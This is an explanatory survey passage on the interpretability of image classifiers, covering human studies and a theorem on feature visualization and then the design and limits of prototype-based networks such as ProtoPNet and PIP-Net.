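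Casper and colleagues also found faults that nobody had planted. Using an unaltered classifier, they first synthesised patches that made it confuse one class with another. They then searched 265,457 natural pictures for those that produced similar activations inside the network, and pasted the best of these into photographs. A cat pasted onto an envelope, for instance, could make the network answer "carton". Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9 percent of the selected natural patches changed the answer as intended in at least half of the photographs. Patches cut from pictures of the intended class itself had a success rate of 10.4 percent. The synthetic patches suggested which natural pictures to try, and the evidence of a fault came from measuring the effect of those pictures.

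### Predicting how a unit will respond

An easier test than finding a fault is whether a person who has seen a unit's synthetic images can tell which of two photographs will activate the unit more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using Inception-V1, the network that Olah and colleagues used for much of their work. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very little, and had to choose which of two new photographs activates it more. The 18 reference images were synthetic in one condition, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and photographs from the ImageNet validation set in another. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline that a good explanation method ought to beat.

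People chose correctly 82 percent of the time (± 4, two standard errors) with synthetic images and 92 percent (± 2) with photographs. Guessing would give 50 percent. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing.

Only ten people took part in this experiment, but a second one with 23 participants gave the same ranking. People familiar with such networks did no better there than others. When participants saw just one strongly activating image per unit, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly selected units with units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as especially interpretable. Participants did slightly better on the selected units, but the difference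 was not significant, and photographs were more helpful for these units too.

These figures are close to an upper limit for this kind of task. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation because they wanted to know how well people could do under the best conditions. Telling apart two photographs with middling activations would be harder, and most photographs a network receives are of that kind. Reference photographs would also be expected to help participants more than synthetic images do, because they came from the same collection as the new photographs. A participant who sees nine dogs can choose the dog without knowing what the unit responds to. That participant would fail if the unit responded to grass and one of the new photographs showed a cow in a meadow.

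Supporters of synthetic images could reply that prediction is the wrong test, since Olah and colleagues claimed that these images separate causes from what merely accompanies them. *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested that claim. Participants were asked which of two patches covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation more. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to answer this. The study found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did, so if the images do have the claimed advantage, people do not manage to use it.

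In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to a range of networks and found that size alone did not make networks easier to interpret. The weak results are therefore unlikely to disappear just because networks grow.

 

More recent work has pointed out that photographs are flawed explanations too. Zhou and colleagues object to the usual practice of selecting every picture whose activation exceeds a threshold. When high activations are rare, most of the selected pictures lie just above the threshold, so a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them. They compared this practice with their own method in a toy example with two-dimensional data, using the same average activation for both. A slight increase in the target changed the selected distribution by 0.035 on a scale from 0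 to 1, compared with 0.019 for their method. The toy example involved no people and no real network, so it does not overturn the ranking that Borowski and colleagues found. A more basic weakness is that a collection of photographs can only show features that it contains. For example, a collection without forks cannot reveal that the network responds to forks as if they were cicadas.

### Are synthetic images processed like photographs?

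People might do badly with synthetic images because the images are hard to read, or because they do not represent how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the second possibility without human participants in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that photographs of cats share features such as paws, so these photographs should activate some of the same units on the way to the "cat" score. If a synthetic cat image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of these units too.

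They tested this on Inception-V1, using the method of Olah and colleagues to make images for its class scores. Class scores suit this test because we know what each one should respond to, which we don't know for units in the middle of the network. For a given layer, they recorded all activations for two images and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the activations have the same order from lowest to highest for both images and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

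A raw correlation is difficult to interpret, because some layers respond similarly to almost any two images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed each result on a scale between two reference values. With $s_{\text{same}}$ for the average similarity of two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes and $s_{\text{syn}}$ for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class, the normalized similarity is

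$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, a cat and an airplane have 0.10, and a synthetic cat and a cat photograph have 0.12. The normalized similarity is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the synthetic image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a value of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than an airplane does.

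The normalized similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The rise is not surprising, since the search pushes up a score at the very end of the network, and Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers may have come about in different ways. The low values are a problem because they extend to layers whose units, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects and other complex features. Differences in only the earliest layers would not matter much, because a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its fine texture.

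To check whether any unusual image would fail as synthetic images do, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with reference values from two other collections. One was a newer version of ImageNet, on which networks are noticeably less accurate, and the other contained objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In both cases, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the kind of photograph therefore cannot explain the result, but synthetic images may be much further from ordinary photographs than either collection is.

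Geirhos and colleagues regard passing this check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a synthetic image. It is necessary because an image that the network processes along a different route cannot show how photographs reach the same score. It is not sufficient because an image can pass and still mislead. If all cows in the training set stood on grass and a unit responded only to the grass, a realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would activate the network much as the photographs do and would pass, but anyone looking at it would conclude that the unit detects cows. The image of a hull with water had the same defect.

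Failing the check is serious evidence, but not quite as conclusive as Geirhos and colleagues suggest when they write that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They compare whole layers, including the many units that respond to backgrounds and have little to do with the class, so an image containing only the features that raise the class score would lose some similarity. They also ran the check on only one network, with ten randomly chosen classes, and acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The check does establish that a high class score alone is not enough reason to assume that a synthetic image affects the network as a photograph would.

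### What the highest point of a function leaves open

Better priors might produce images that pass the check, so Geirhos and colleagues also considered what a person could infer if the search worked perfectly. They describe a unit or class probability as a function $f$ whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. The person learns the lowest and highest outputs and which input gives each. The person then has to predict the output for other inputs from this information, using any rule.

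Two networks can have the same highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images but score other images very differently. Let $a$ and $b$ be two features of an image, each between 0 and 1, so that all possible images form a unit square. One network computes the score $0.9a + 0.1b$ and another computes $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both scores are lowest at $(0, 0)$, where they are 0, and highest at $(1, 1)$, where they are 1, so a perfect search returns the same images and values for both networks. But at $(1, 0)$ one score is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. Any single prediction for this point is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the networks, and a reader can't tell from the images whether the score there is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

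The theorem turns this into a general statement. Someone who knows only the lowest and highest outputs can always predict the value halfway between them, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, knowing where the extremes lie cannot guarantee anything better. For every function $f$ of such a kind and every prediction rule, there is a function $f'$ of the same kind with the same extremes as $f$, for which the prediction $D(x)$ satisfies

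$$\max_x \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof uses functions hardly more complicated than the two above. With a single input $x$, one function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. Another climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and then stays there. Both have their minimum at $x = 0$ and their maximum at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Neural networks can compute both exactly, so knowing that $f$ is a neural network does not help.

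Geirhos and colleagues then add assumptions about the function to find out when the extremes would be enough.

| What is known about the function | Do the extremes guarantee good predictions of other outputs? | Do they show whether an output is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
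| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It curves only upwards (convex) | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Some of these assumptions help a little. For convex functions, the smallest error bound any rule can guarantee falls from half the range to a quarter. A limit on steepness helps when it barely lets the function rise from its minimum to its maximum, because the function must then climb in a nearly straight line.

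The row for weighted sums is the most striking, since these classifiers are the easiest to explain from their weights. The theorem is less sweeping for them because some weighted sums can be recovered from their extremes. In the proof, Geirhos and colleagues mistakenly count every weighted sum with a minimum at $(0, 0)$ as recoverable. The two scores above are counterexamples, because their extremes determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights. Correcting this makes the negative result slightly stronger.

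The result also depends on the set of images the search allows. If the search limits the norm of the image to 1 instead of keeping each feature between 0 and 1, each image is proportional to the weights, as in the hull-and-water example with independent features. The two networks then produce different images, at about $(0.99, 0.11)$ and $(0.11, 0.99)$. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty can have this effect for weighted sums. In a deep network, the weights and the image have no such simple relation.

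### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that a misleading counterpart exists for a given function, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are too simple to dismiss as artificial, yet they leave open how likely such functions are in trained networks. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 82 percent that Borowski and colleagues measured. People's expectations about units may happen to be right for networks trained on photographs. The theorem implies only that these expectations would be wrong for some other network with the same synthetic images, and that one cannot tell from the images which network one has.

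The theorem also limits what a person can learn from the extremes alone, but researchers can usually test other inputs. One measurement at $(1, 0)$ distinguishes the two small networks. The corresponding test for a real classifier is to show it a dumbbell without an arm, or a fork without a cicada. Adding more extremes is less helpful. Geirhos and colleagues expect their argument to extend to the five or ten highest peaks of a function, and to the most strongly activating photographs, because two functions can agree at all of these points and differ nearby. They describe the network as a black box, but its owner can read every weight and activation, and the theorem does not apply to methods that use this information.

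Geirhos and colleagues showed that a person with access to a network can change its synthetic images almost arbitrarily while barely changing its accuracy on natural images. They therefore consider the images unreliable for auditors who did not train the network, such as regulators.

They advise everyone else to use activation maximization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They recommend combining the images with other methods, including photographs from the data, and running their similarity check on any new way of making images. The planted-fault experiments fit this advice. Synthetic images led people to forks and spoons they might never have thought of, but the images often didn't help, and only a test on the network could tell the two cases apart.

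Geirhos and colleagues also reason that if simple functions are easier to infer from their extremes, units that behave more simply should be easier for people to interpret. They tested this with human data from Zimmermann and colleagues on 84 units of Inception-V1. For each unit, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less during the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. The correlation weakened over the full search, and a different measure of straightness showed almost no correlation (0.02), so they treat the finding as preliminary. They still suggest designing or training networks to have simpler structure, because an explanation method can guarantee more about a network when it can rely on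 how the network was built.

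## A network that classifies by comparing inputs with learned prototypes

Solving a new problem by comparing it with known cases is called case-based reasoning, and computer programs did it long before deep learning. Li and colleagues built a prototype network that learns both the cases and how to compare them. The network's last steps before the answer are simple enough to do by hand.

### From a picture to class probabilities

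An encoder $f$, which is an ordinary convolutional network, first turns the image $x$ into a short list of numbers, $z = f(x)$. This list is a point in the latent space. The next layer stores $m$ prototypes, $p_1, \dots, p_m$, which are points in the same space, and computes the squared distance from $z$ to each of them. A matrix $W$ contains one weight for every pair of a class and a prototype. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the distances,

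$$d_j = \lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad S_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, d_j ,$$

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network also has a decoder $g$, which turns a point in the latent space back into a picture. Passing a prototype through the decoder gives a person something to look at, but the class scores do not depend on the decoder.

Comparing pixels directly would work badly, because shifting a digit slightly to the left changes the values of many pixels. The encoder can learn to place the original and shifted pictures close together.

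Suppose there are three classes with one prototype each, and each class score is minus the distance to that class's prototype. $W$ then has −1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For one photograph, the squared distances to the boat, car and horse prototypes are 0.5, 2 and 3.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Class score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.77 |
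| Car | 2 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 3 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.06 |

The explanation consists of the distances, the weights and the decoded pictures of the prototypes. The network answers "boat" because the photograph is closest to the boat prototype. The car prototype is 1.5 units further away, which makes "boat" $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as probable as "car". A user can also work out what would change the answer. For example, the network would answer "car" if the distance to the car prototype fell below 0.5 and nothing else changed.

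The distances also contain information that the probabilities lack. If we add 10 to all three distances, the probabilities are still 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A picture that resembles none of the prototypes can therefore receive a high probability for one class, and the user could see the lack of resemblance only from the distances.

### What each term of the objective does

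Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes, the weights and the decoder together. The objective has four terms,

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 ,$$

where $E$ is the cross-entropy and the coefficients set how much the other terms count. For $n$ training images $x_i$, these terms are

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert_2^2 ,$$

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i} \lVert p_j - f(x_i) \rVert_2^2 , \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

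Without $E$, nothing would connect the distances with the labels. The prototypes might still represent groups of similar pictures, but not necessarily the classes. $R$ measures how well the decoder reconstructs each training image from its encoding. Without $R$, the decoder would not learn to produce images. $R$ also makes the encoder keep enough information to reconstruct the image, including information that is useless for classification.

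$R_1$ is small when every prototype lies close to the encoding of at least one training image. A network can classify accurately without this. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, an image encoded as (0.2, 0) has squared distances of 0.04 and 0.64 from prototypes at (0, 0) and (1, 0). If we move the prototypes to (0, 5) and (1, 5), the squared distances become 25.04 and 25.64. The difference is still 0.6, and the move doesn't change the difference for any other image either, so with weights of −1 no prediction changes. But if the encoder places all real images near the horizontal axis, the decoder was not trained on points at a height of 5, and its pictures of the two prototypes might not resemble real images.

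$R_2$ is small when every training image has a prototype nearby. It would also penalise the move in this example, but it only affects prototypes that are nearest to some image, so the others can drift freely. $R_1$ alone isn't sufficient either, because it would be zero if all the prototypes were equal to the encoding of the same training image.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing these two terms from a network trained to recognise the viewing angle of computer-generated cars. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images, whether or not $R_2$ was present. With $R_1$ but without $R_2$, some prototypes resembled each other and the set did not cover the whole range of inputs. These results come from judging a few sets of eleven pictures by eye, but they match what one would expect from the formulas.

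Finding the nearest of all training images at every step would take too long, so in practice $R_1$ uses the nearest image in a small random batch. This image changes from step to step, and no prototype is tied to a particular example. The objective also does not fix the scale of the latent space. If the encoder and the prototypes shrink to half their size, all squared distances fall to a quarter, and weights four times as large give the same predictions. A distance of 0.5 therefore means little unless a user compares it with other distances in the same network and looks at the weights.

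### Digits, cars and clothes

The main study used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 55,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The encoder reduces the 784 pixels of a digit to 40 numbers, and the network has 15 prototypes for the ten classes. It classified 99.22 percent of the test digits correctly. When Li and colleagues replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of 15 units, accuracy was 99.24 percent. When they also removed the decoder, leaving a regular convolutional network, it was 99.23 percent. The prototype network thus made only one or two more errors than the alternatives. The task leaves little room for a difference, however, because a network from 1998 had already reached 99.2 percent.

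Most of the decoded prototypes look like clear handwritten digits. Three resemble a 6, each with a slightly different loop or angle. Three resemble a 2, two resemble a 3, and the other seven digits have one prototype each. For one test image of a 6, the three "6" prototypes were the nearest, one of them by a clear margin, and the network assigned the correct class a probability of 99.99 percent.

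The learned weights are harder to read than those in the boat example. The "8" prototype has a weight of −20.45 for class 8, so a large distance from it counts strongly against an 8. It also has a weight of 7.77 for class 1, so being unlike this 8 counts in favor of a 1. A picture at a squared distance of 0.5 from the prototype loses 10.2 points for "8" and gains 3.9 points for "1". One of the prototypes that look like a 2 would mislead someone who saw it without its weights, which are −2.69 for class 2, −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8. Li and colleagues point out that this picture resembles a 7 if one hides its tail, and an 8 if one joins two of its ends.

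On the car images, the network reached 93.5 percent accuracy, and a version without the decoder and prototypes reached 94.2 percent. This is a difference of one image, since the test set had only 154. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the prototype network reached 89.95 percent, while published results for convolutional networks of similar complexity ranged from 87.6 to 92.5 percent.

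Li and colleagues also draw conclusions from the decoded pictures. All the car prototypes have the same average colour, which they take as a sign that colour is unimportant to how the network classifies the angle. The picture is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. $R_2$ pulls each prototype towards the average of the encodings around it, and the average of red, white and blue cars may decode to a car of middling colour whether or not the classifier uses colour. A better test would be to change a car's colour and measure how its distances to the prototypes change. Li and colleagues also infer that the outline of clothes matters more than fine detail, because the clothes prototypes lack stripes and collars. But the decoder reconstructs 784 pixels from only 40 numbers, so it may have lost the detail.

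All three collections contain small, simple pictures with one centred object, so good results on them do not show whether the design works for harder tasks. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) applied the same architecture to heart signals from premature babies, where the classes are degrees of slowing and overlap considerably. It classified 92.1 percent of the signals correctly, but the prototypes moved towards extreme cases. $R_1$ does not prevent this, since an extreme example is still a training example. Gee and colleagues added a penalty for prototypes that lie close together, which made the prototypes more varied and, in the best setting, raised accuracy to 93.1 percent. On breathing signals, the same penalty raised accuracy in one setting and lowered it in others, mostly by less than the variation between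 runs.

The decoder works less well on photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), three of whom helped develop the original network, write in *This Looks Like That* that that network's decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when it learns from natural images. *AutoProtoNet* (2022), which describes a related network with a decoder, reports that prototypes for small colour photographs were generally too blurry for a person to judge what the model had learned about a class. The photographs' low resolution probably contributed to this.

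*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) keeps the decoder but trains it differently. The encoder outputs a small region of the latent space instead of a single point, and the decoder learns from random points in this region, so it should be better at decoding prototypes that lie some way from the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network reached 84.6 percent accuracy, compared with 83.9 percent for the same encoder with an ordinary classifier. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 92.2 and 92.3 percent. A prototype network with a decoder can therefore match an ordinary one on small photographs, but the encoders were also small, and the result might not hold with much stronger ones.

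### How much of the network the explanation covers

The claim that the explanation is faithful to the network holds exactly for the part after the encoder, where we can calculate the effect of changing a distance or a weight. For example, if the distance to the horse prototype fell from 3 to 1 while the others stayed the same, the horse score would rise from −3 to −1 and its probability from 0.06 to 0.33.

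This holds only if the user sees all the numbers. With learned weights, showing just the nearest prototype is not enough. It would be enough with one prototype per class and equal weights, because the nearest prototype would then decide the answer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin and five prototypes, in which the network computes similarities, so a higher number means a closer match. One image has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The highest belongs to a royal penguin's beak, and the network answers "royal penguin" by 115 points to 47. Another image has similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The beak is still the best match, with the same value, but the two emperor penguin prototypes now add so much that the network answers "emperor penguin" by 137 points to 115. A user shown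 only the best match would see the beak as the explanation for both answers.

Soria and colleagues also calculated how many prototypes, starting with the most similar, one has to list before the answer is certain for ProtoPNet, a later network that compares parts of pictures. The average was 8.8 for handwritten digits and 41.4 for CIFAR-10. The digit network of Li and colleagues has only 15 prototypes, so a user can look at them all, but the complete explanation also includes 150 weights, which makes it accurate but hardly simple.

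A more serious gap is that the explanation does not show why the encoder placed the picture where it did before the distances were computed. The encoder is as opaque as any other deep network. In the digit study, it has four convolutional layers between the pixels and the 40 numbers. A reader told that a picture was classified as a boat because it is close to the boat prototype must still ask why it is close, and the decoded picture may suggest the wrong answer.

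For example, suppose an encoder represents each picture as two numbers. The first is 0.01 if the picture contains a hull and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it contains water and 0 otherwise. The boat prototype is the encoding of a real photograph of a boat on water, (0.01, 1). A decoder can multiply the first number by 100 and draw the hull as clearly as the water. But the squared distance from the prototype to a picture of empty water, (0, 1), is only 0.0001, while the squared distance to a boat on land, (0.01, 0), is 1. The hull has almost no effect on the classification, although anyone who saw the decoded prototype would assume that it mattered. If every boat in the training set was on water and no other picture contained water, all four terms of the objective could still be small. Testing the network on a picture of empty water would reveal the problem.

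Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found something similar in trained networks. They trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, after strongly compressing those of 100 species in a way a person can barely see. When they gave the network an uncompressed test photograph of one of these 100 species, its similarity to the matching prototype dropped sharply. The network had learned to rely partly on traces of the compression, which a user could not have discovered from the prototype pictures. In another experiment, an almost invisible change to the pixels led the network to match a prototype of a bird's head with a bird's stomach, while still naming the correct species. These tests did not include the network of Li and colleagues, but it also relies on distances in the latent space of a convolutional encoder, so there is little reason to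 expect it to be immune.

The decoder is another place where the explanation can go wrong, because its picture is not on the path from input to class. Replacing the decoder with one that draws a teapot for every prototype would not change a single prediction. How well the picture represents the prototype therefore depends on training. If $x_i$ is the training image whose encoding lies nearest to the prototype $p_j$, the difference between this image and the decoded prototype has an upper limit:

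$$\lVert g(p_j) - x_i \rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(p_j) - g(f(x_i)) \rVert + \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert .$$

The last part is the error in redrawing the training image, which $R$ keeps small. For the digits, Li and colleagues report an average squared error of 4.22 over all 784 pixels, which means a pixel is typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other part depends on how far the prototype is from the encoded image, which $R_1$ keeps small, and on how quickly the decoder's picture changes between the two points. Li and colleagues expect nearby points to give similar pictures because the decoder is a continuous function. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, because a continuous function can still be very steep.

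### Decoded prototypes and images from a generator

A decoded prototype can look much like the result of activation maximization with a trained image generator. Montavon and colleagues used activation maximization this way on a classifier of handwritten digits and obtained sharp, realistic digits that the classifier labelled with full certainty. Both methods pass a vector through a learned decoder, and a decoder trained only to produce digits tends to produce something like a digit.

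They differ in where the vector comes from. A prototype is a parameter of the classifier, so moving it changes the distances and scores for other pictures. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched for a vector after training was complete. Their generator had learned to redraw photographs from the activations of a late layer in a classifier. The search included a small penalty on the norm of the vector, which has 4,096 entries according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). The search changes only these entries and leaves the weights of both networks alone, so discarding the vector would not affect the classifier's predictions.

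The search also involves choices unrelated to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues limited each entry of the vector to a range typical of real photographs, and they chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. Selecting images by their looks therefore favours plausibility without making them more faithful.

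Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator alone determined what the images looked like. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 normal classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator as before, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, so the classifier does influence the result. But the test concerns only broad properties of the image and cannot show where a particular object in it came from. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that grass in a synthetic image of a lawn mower is evidence that the unit responds to grass, but the grass could come from the generator, like the water around the boat.

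In one respect, the generator's image is more closely connected to the network than a decoded prototype is. The classifier processes the generator's image at every step of the search, so the researcher knows that it produces a high activation. The prototype network never has to process its own decoded prototypes. $R$ compares training images with their reconstructions, and no term requires the encoder to map the picture $g(p_j)$ back to $p_j$. Anyone with the trained network can check this by encoding the picture and measuring its distance to the prototype. If the distance is large, the picture misrepresents the prototype. A small distance suggests that the picture is faithful, but it doesn't show which features of the picture matter, as in the example of the boat and the water.

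Later designs have tried to avoid the decoder problem. Chen and colleagues removed the decoder and tied every prototype to a piece of a real training photograph. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) classifies documents by turning each text into an image. Its prototypes are images of the same kind, so the user can look directly at what the network compares with the input. Its accuracy still falls somewhat short.

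## Prototypes that stand for parts of an image

Two species of sparrow may differ only in the pattern on their heads, a small part of what a prototype for a whole picture has to represent. Chen and colleagues therefore gave their network, ProtoPNet, prototypes that each stand for part of a picture. The finished network needs no decoder because users can look directly at the piece of a training photograph that each prototype encodes.

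### From patches to a score for each species

The encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a vector of 128 to 512 numbers at each position. These 49 vectors are called patches, because each corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. A prototype $p_j$ is a single vector of the same length. The network computes its squared distance to every patch $z$, converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest:

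$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small. If it is 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give similarities of 9.2, 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7. At large distances the similarity approaches zero, so a prototype that matches nothing in the picture hardly affects the scores. In the network of Li and colleagues, by contrast, a large distance could change a score a lot.

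Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in total. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of the species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, the two matches add 10.9 points to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The explanation shows the matching pieces side by side, with their similarities and weights.

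### Training in three stages

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the encoder and the prototypes but keep the final weights fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others, so resembling another species' prototype lowers the score for the correct one. The objective adds a clustering term and a separation term to the cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

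Here $z$ runs over the patches of training image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its correct species. The clustering term is small when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term is small when every patch of every training image is far from the prototypes of other species. Neither term keeps two prototypes of the same species apart, so a species' ten prototypes may not show ten different parts.

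The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. This does exactly what the term $R_1$ in the network of Li and colleagues did only approximately. Moving the prototypes could change some predictions, however, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the moves are small enough relative to the distances between patches and prototypes, each class score changes in the harmful direction by at most

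$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how large the moves may be. A correct prediction is safe if its score leads by at least twice this amount. With ten prototypes per species, that means a lead of about 14 to 16 points, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing contributed together. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 between a prototype and other species, instead of −0.5. It is reassuring about very confident predictions but says little about close ones.

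The third stage adjusts only the final weights. It penalizes the absolute values of the weights that connect each prototype to species other than its own, which pushes most of these weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues use this penalty to avoid explanations of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

They compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same convolutional layers and the same photographs, cropped to the bird.

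| Convolutional layers from | ProtoPNet accuracy (%) | Ordinary network accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet did better with the two VGG networks and up to 3.5 percentage points worse with the other four. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best networks of the time. The combined score has the same form as a single network's score, but its full explanation involves three times as many prototypes.

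A single ProtoPNet has more prototypes than anyone would read through. In *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues found that listing the ten highest similarities for a bird photograph was never enough to guarantee the network's prediction. A guarantee required 427 of the 2,000 similarities on average, 306 for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones. Their calculation establishes that a short list leaves out a large part of the sum. They conclude that some samples match the usual short explanation but receive a different label. The calculation does not quite establish this, because it lets the unlisted similarities take any values up to the lowest listed one, and perhaps no photograph produces the combinations that would change the prediction.

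### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

In *PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues tried to make explanations shorter and prototypes easier to recognise. They suspected that ProtoPNet's training encourages prototypes that mix unrelated things, because it assumes that images of one class share the same parts. In their example, one class consists of drawings that contain a sun or a dog. A network could place suns and dogs close together in its latent space, learn a single prototype for both, and still classify every drawing correctly.

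PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. The encoder outputs $D$ numbers at each position of the grid, one per prototype, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. Ideally, one number is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so that each patch belongs to one prototype. The highest value over all positions is the prototype's presence score $p_d$, and the score for class $k$ is

$$S_k = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\, \omega_{dk}, \qquad \omega_{dk} \ge 0 .$$

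To score a class, the model multiplies each prototype's presence score by its weight for that class and adds the results. If two prototypes have presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 2 and 3 for "boat", they add 1.8 and 2.4 points. Since no weight is negative, finding a part never lowers a class's score. An image with no familiar parts scores near zero for every class, which a user can treat as no answer. A PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, with a threshold that accepted 95 percent of pet photographs, also accepted 0.9 percent of car photographs and 12.9 percent of bird photographs.

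Training starts with the prototypes and uses class labels only afterwards. The program alters each photograph in two ways that a person would consider unimportant, such as small changes of colour, and one term of the objective rewards the encoder for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. The encoder could satisfy this term by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear in every batch.

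During this later training, PIP-Net applies the function $\log(S_k^2 + 1)$ to the scores before the usual softmax. Suppose three classes have scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, and the second is correct. An ordinary softmax already gives it a probability of 0.98, so reducing the other scores would barely lower the loss. With the logarithm, the probability is only 0.85, so lowering the weights that support the wrong classes still helps. Over 99 percent of the weights end up at zero.

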